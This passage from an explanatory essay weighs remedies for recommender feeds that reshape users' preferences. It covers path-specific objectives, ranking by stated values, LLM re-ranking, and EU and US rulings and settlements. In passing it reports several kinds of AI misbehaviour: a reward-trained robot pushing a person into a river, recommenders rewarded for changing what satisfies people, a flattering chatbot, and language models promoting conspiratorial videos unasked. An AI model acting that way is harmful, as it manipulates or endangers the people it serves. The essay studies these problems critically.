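The paper illustrates this with a robot fetching ice cream. A long path earns 1 point because the ice cream melts. A short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. A robot trained in the ordinary way pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. Under the path-specific objective, the robot calculates its reward as if the person were still there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. But if the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path.

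If a friend got Ana interested in restoration, a recommender trained like this would adjust its recommendations, but it would have no incentive to create or prevent that interest. Carroll and colleagues' penalty would still compare her new tastes with her starting ones.

Three versions of the method slowed the change in readers' interests on the toy news site without meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. They did not stop the change, because even random recommendations move readers' interests in that simulation, and accurate ones move them faster.

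The method therefore protects people only if accidental influence is unlikely to harm them, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since people encounter influences from many directions, but they say stability is hard to prove. The X experiment is a reason to doubt that these preferences are stable, because the algorithm shifted some opinions, perhaps only as a by-product. To use the method, engineers also need to know how users would have developed under the default. Experiments generally cannot show this beyond a single step, so engineers would again have to rely on a simulation of their users.

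### Ranking by what people say they value

A platform could ask people what they want from a feed, or ask them later whether they were glad they watched something. It could then train a model to predict their answers and add that prediction to the scoring formula. Suppose the knife video scores 0.60 for engagement and the Spanish lesson 0.39, as on Ana's first evening. Suppose also that the predicted probability that she will say on Sunday she was glad she watched is 0.10 for the knife video and 0.70 for the lesson. The lesson is 0.21 behind on engagement and 0.60 ahead on the prediction, so it ranks higher once the weight on the prediction exceeds 0.21 ÷ 0.60, or 0.35.

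This would give the system a standard other than Ana's behaviour late at night. It would also help address the fourth claim behind the fear, that people lose the ability to correct what is happening to them. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an essay published by the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, gives the starker example of a recovering alcoholic who does not want to be offered drinks.

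Relying on users' answers can also go wrong. A system rewarded for predicted satisfaction has an incentive to change what satisfies people, or to favour items that merely get good ratings, as the flattering version of ChatGPT did. Ana's answers today would also reflect a year of watching restoration videos, while relying on her answers from last year would risk value lock-in. Few people will use a setting they have to find and fill in, since they seldom use the controls that feeds already have.

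Language models can apply such wishes by re-ranking a feed according to instructions in ordinary language. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested this on YouTube's sidebar. They used the recorded viewing histories of 97 Americans, reconstructed the 30 recommendations beside each video, and had three language models reorder them. In one version, they asked the models only for a good match with the viewer's recent history. In the other, they also asked for a wider range of topics and political views, and for conspiratorial or extreme videos to be ranked lower.

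The table covers right-leaning viewing histories. Each figure is the probability that a conspiratorial or extreme video ranks above another video chosen at random, so 0.50 means the ranking neither promotes nor demotes such material.

| Ranking | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's own order | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Match the viewer's history | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
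| Match, broaden and demote | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

With the simpler instruction, two of the three models moved this material up for people who had already watched some of it, though nobody had asked for that. GPT-5.6 Sol was the exception, possibly because of its own safeguards. All three also favoured videos that shared the viewer's politics. Ghasemian and colleagues warn that careless use of language models could intensify the problems of existing recommenders. In a related test, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 590 of 600 requests to favour partisan videos, but a platform that relied on such a model would depend on another company's choices about what to refuse.

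The fuller instruction lost most of the improvement in relevance, but the result still matched viewers' interests at least as well as YouTube's order. The researchers tested the lists offline, so they don't know what people would have watched or whether watching it would have changed them. Their labels are also rough. Human judges disagreed with the labelling model on more than a third of the videos it flagged as conspiratorial or extreme, so a platform that demoted every video flagged by such a model would demote many ordinary political videos.

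In this case, the company writes the re-ranking instruction, rather than Ana. Re-ranking would give her more control if she could write the instruction herself or choose an outside tool to write it. Otherwise, it replaces one company objective with another, though perhaps a better one.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to physical and mental wellbeing. They must repeat the assessment every year. The Act does not ban feeds that change people's preferences, but these platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use a profile of the user. Like X's chronological tab, that option may do little for someone who switches to it after a personalized feed has already changed their preferences.

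The European Commission, which enforces the act against these platforms, has begun to treat feed design as a risk in its own right. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the app's highly personalised recommender (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). According to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA*, officials found that users could easily dismiss TikTok's screen-time tools and that its parental controls required too much time and skill from parents. The Commission wants TikTok to disable features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender.

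The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) followed in July, after an investigation that began in May 2024, according to PPC Land. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) reports that the Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". The recommender request addresses the second claim behind the fear more directly than a time limit does, because it concerns what the system optimises. But Verfassungsblog calls the decision's legal basis contestable, and "less engagement-oriented" does not specify which weight engineers should change.

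A further finding against TikTok in November concerned "rabbit holes", in which a feed keeps showing someone similar harmful material. TikTok called the finding "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) cites Amnesty International's tests, in which a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones within an hour, including some about suicidal thoughts. The tests show how quickly a feed can narrow but not how the videos change a child, though the bereaved parents Amnesty interviewed described severe effects.

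All three findings are preliminary, so none of them imposes a fine or requires a new design. A final decision could cost TikTok's owner, ByteDance, up to 6% of its worldwide turnover (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). ByteDance reportedly hoped for turnover of as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion. The act has already produced binding results on other subjects. In December 2025, TikTok settled the part of its case about advertising transparency with binding commitments, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

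Dittmer blames the slow pace on how the act works. Platforms assess their own risks, and regulators then have to prove, without clear standards to judge by, that the assessment or the response was inadequate. She wants the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act and Kids Act to require companies to show that their designs are safe. She also wants feeds to run by default on preferences that people have expressly stated.

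The EU's AI Act comes closer to banning manipulation itself. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The essay on manipulation methods had criticised a draft that covered only subliminal techniques and asked lawmakers to count lost time and lost autonomy as harms. The final text covers more techniques but does not list those two harms.

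Ana's feed would probably not break this rule. It deceived nobody, and losing interest in Spanish is hard to describe as significant harm. Even a worse case would be difficult to prove because, as the essay points out, a person's behaviour does not show whether the system informed them, altered their mood or changed their preferences.

### American laws and settlements

Some American states regulate personalized feeds, but only for minors. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, requires a parent's consent before a platform can give anyone under 18 an "addictive feed", which roughly means one that selects posts using data about the user. California passed a similar law that September. A year later, a federal appeals court refused to block the California law's provisions on feeds while the technology industry's challenge continued. These laws change the default, so teenagers don't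 have to notice a problem and look for a setting.

The largest change for American teenagers may come from a lawsuit. In August 2026, Meta went on trial in Oakland, California, over alleged harms to children. Less than ten days later, it settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia for up to $17.1 billion (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion (American Enterprise Institute, *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*, 2026).

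*Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* (Shahid, 2026) lists the settlement's main terms. Meta will cap under-18s' use at two hours a day unless a parent changes the limit, lock them out from midnight until 6 a.m., silence push notifications while school is in session and let them choose a feed without personalisation. The night block affects sleep more directly than any of the technical proposals. The feed option is weaker because teenagers have to choose it. The terms do not address infinite scroll, and Ana, as an adult, would get none of these protections.

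The settlement will also give an independent auditor access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and Meta must produce a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds. However, the auditor's recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute, quoted by Bansal and Hendrix, expects that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents and outside researchers are unlikely to see the data.

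*Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some observers think the concessions in Meta's settlement would have failed constitutional scrutiny if a legislature or judge had imposed them. The settlement leaves the claims of individuals and school districts unresolved, so Meta still faces pressure from other cases.

### Who has a reason to adopt these remedies?

| Remedy | What it would weaken | Who has an interest in it |
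|---|---|---|
| Penalties and path-specific objectives | The reward for changing people (second claim) | Users and regulators; companies only if the cost is small or rivals bear it too |
| Short horizons and context swapping | The same reward, less reliably | Companies that gain little from long-term training |
| Ranking by stated values | The loss of an independent standard (fourth claim) | Users; services that live on subscriptions more than those that sell advertising |
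| Re-ranking with limits | The influence of chosen kinds of content (first claim) | Companies protecting their reputation; makers of outside tools |
| Feeds without profiling | Users' lack of means to act (fourth claim) | Users who have noticed a problem |
| Time limits and night blocks | Effects on sleep and habit (first and third claims) | Parents and states |
| Audits and risk assessments | The absence of outsiders able to step in (fifth claim) | Regulators, courts and researchers |

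Most of these remedies would reduce a company's viewing time if it adopted them alone. When Meta moved some users to chronological feeds in 2020, they spent less time on its platforms and more on TikTok and YouTube. Even a company that believed a limit was good for its users might expect a rival to gain most of the time it lost.

Meta's settlement addresses this problem by withholding about $5 billion of the total unless competitors accept similar restrictions and make comparable payments. If they do, Meta will also lengthen its night block and tighten its daily limit. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, puts the withheld sum at about $5.3 billion and says that YouTube and TikTok would each have to contribute about as much.

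TikTok settled with Alabama a month later on terms that looked similar. According to *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026), TikTok paid $116.2 million up front and will pay another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it. Keller found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors, and she objects to companies using government power this way.

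Unlike most of the other remedies, the arrangement gives both the companies and the states a reason to spread the restrictions. But these extra payments depend on who signs, not on whether teenagers sleep better or regain interests they had dropped. States could test for those effects by starting the night block a few months earlier in some places than in others and comparing the results. They have good reason to check, because the campaign in China that reminded people to go to bed led more of them to keep watching.
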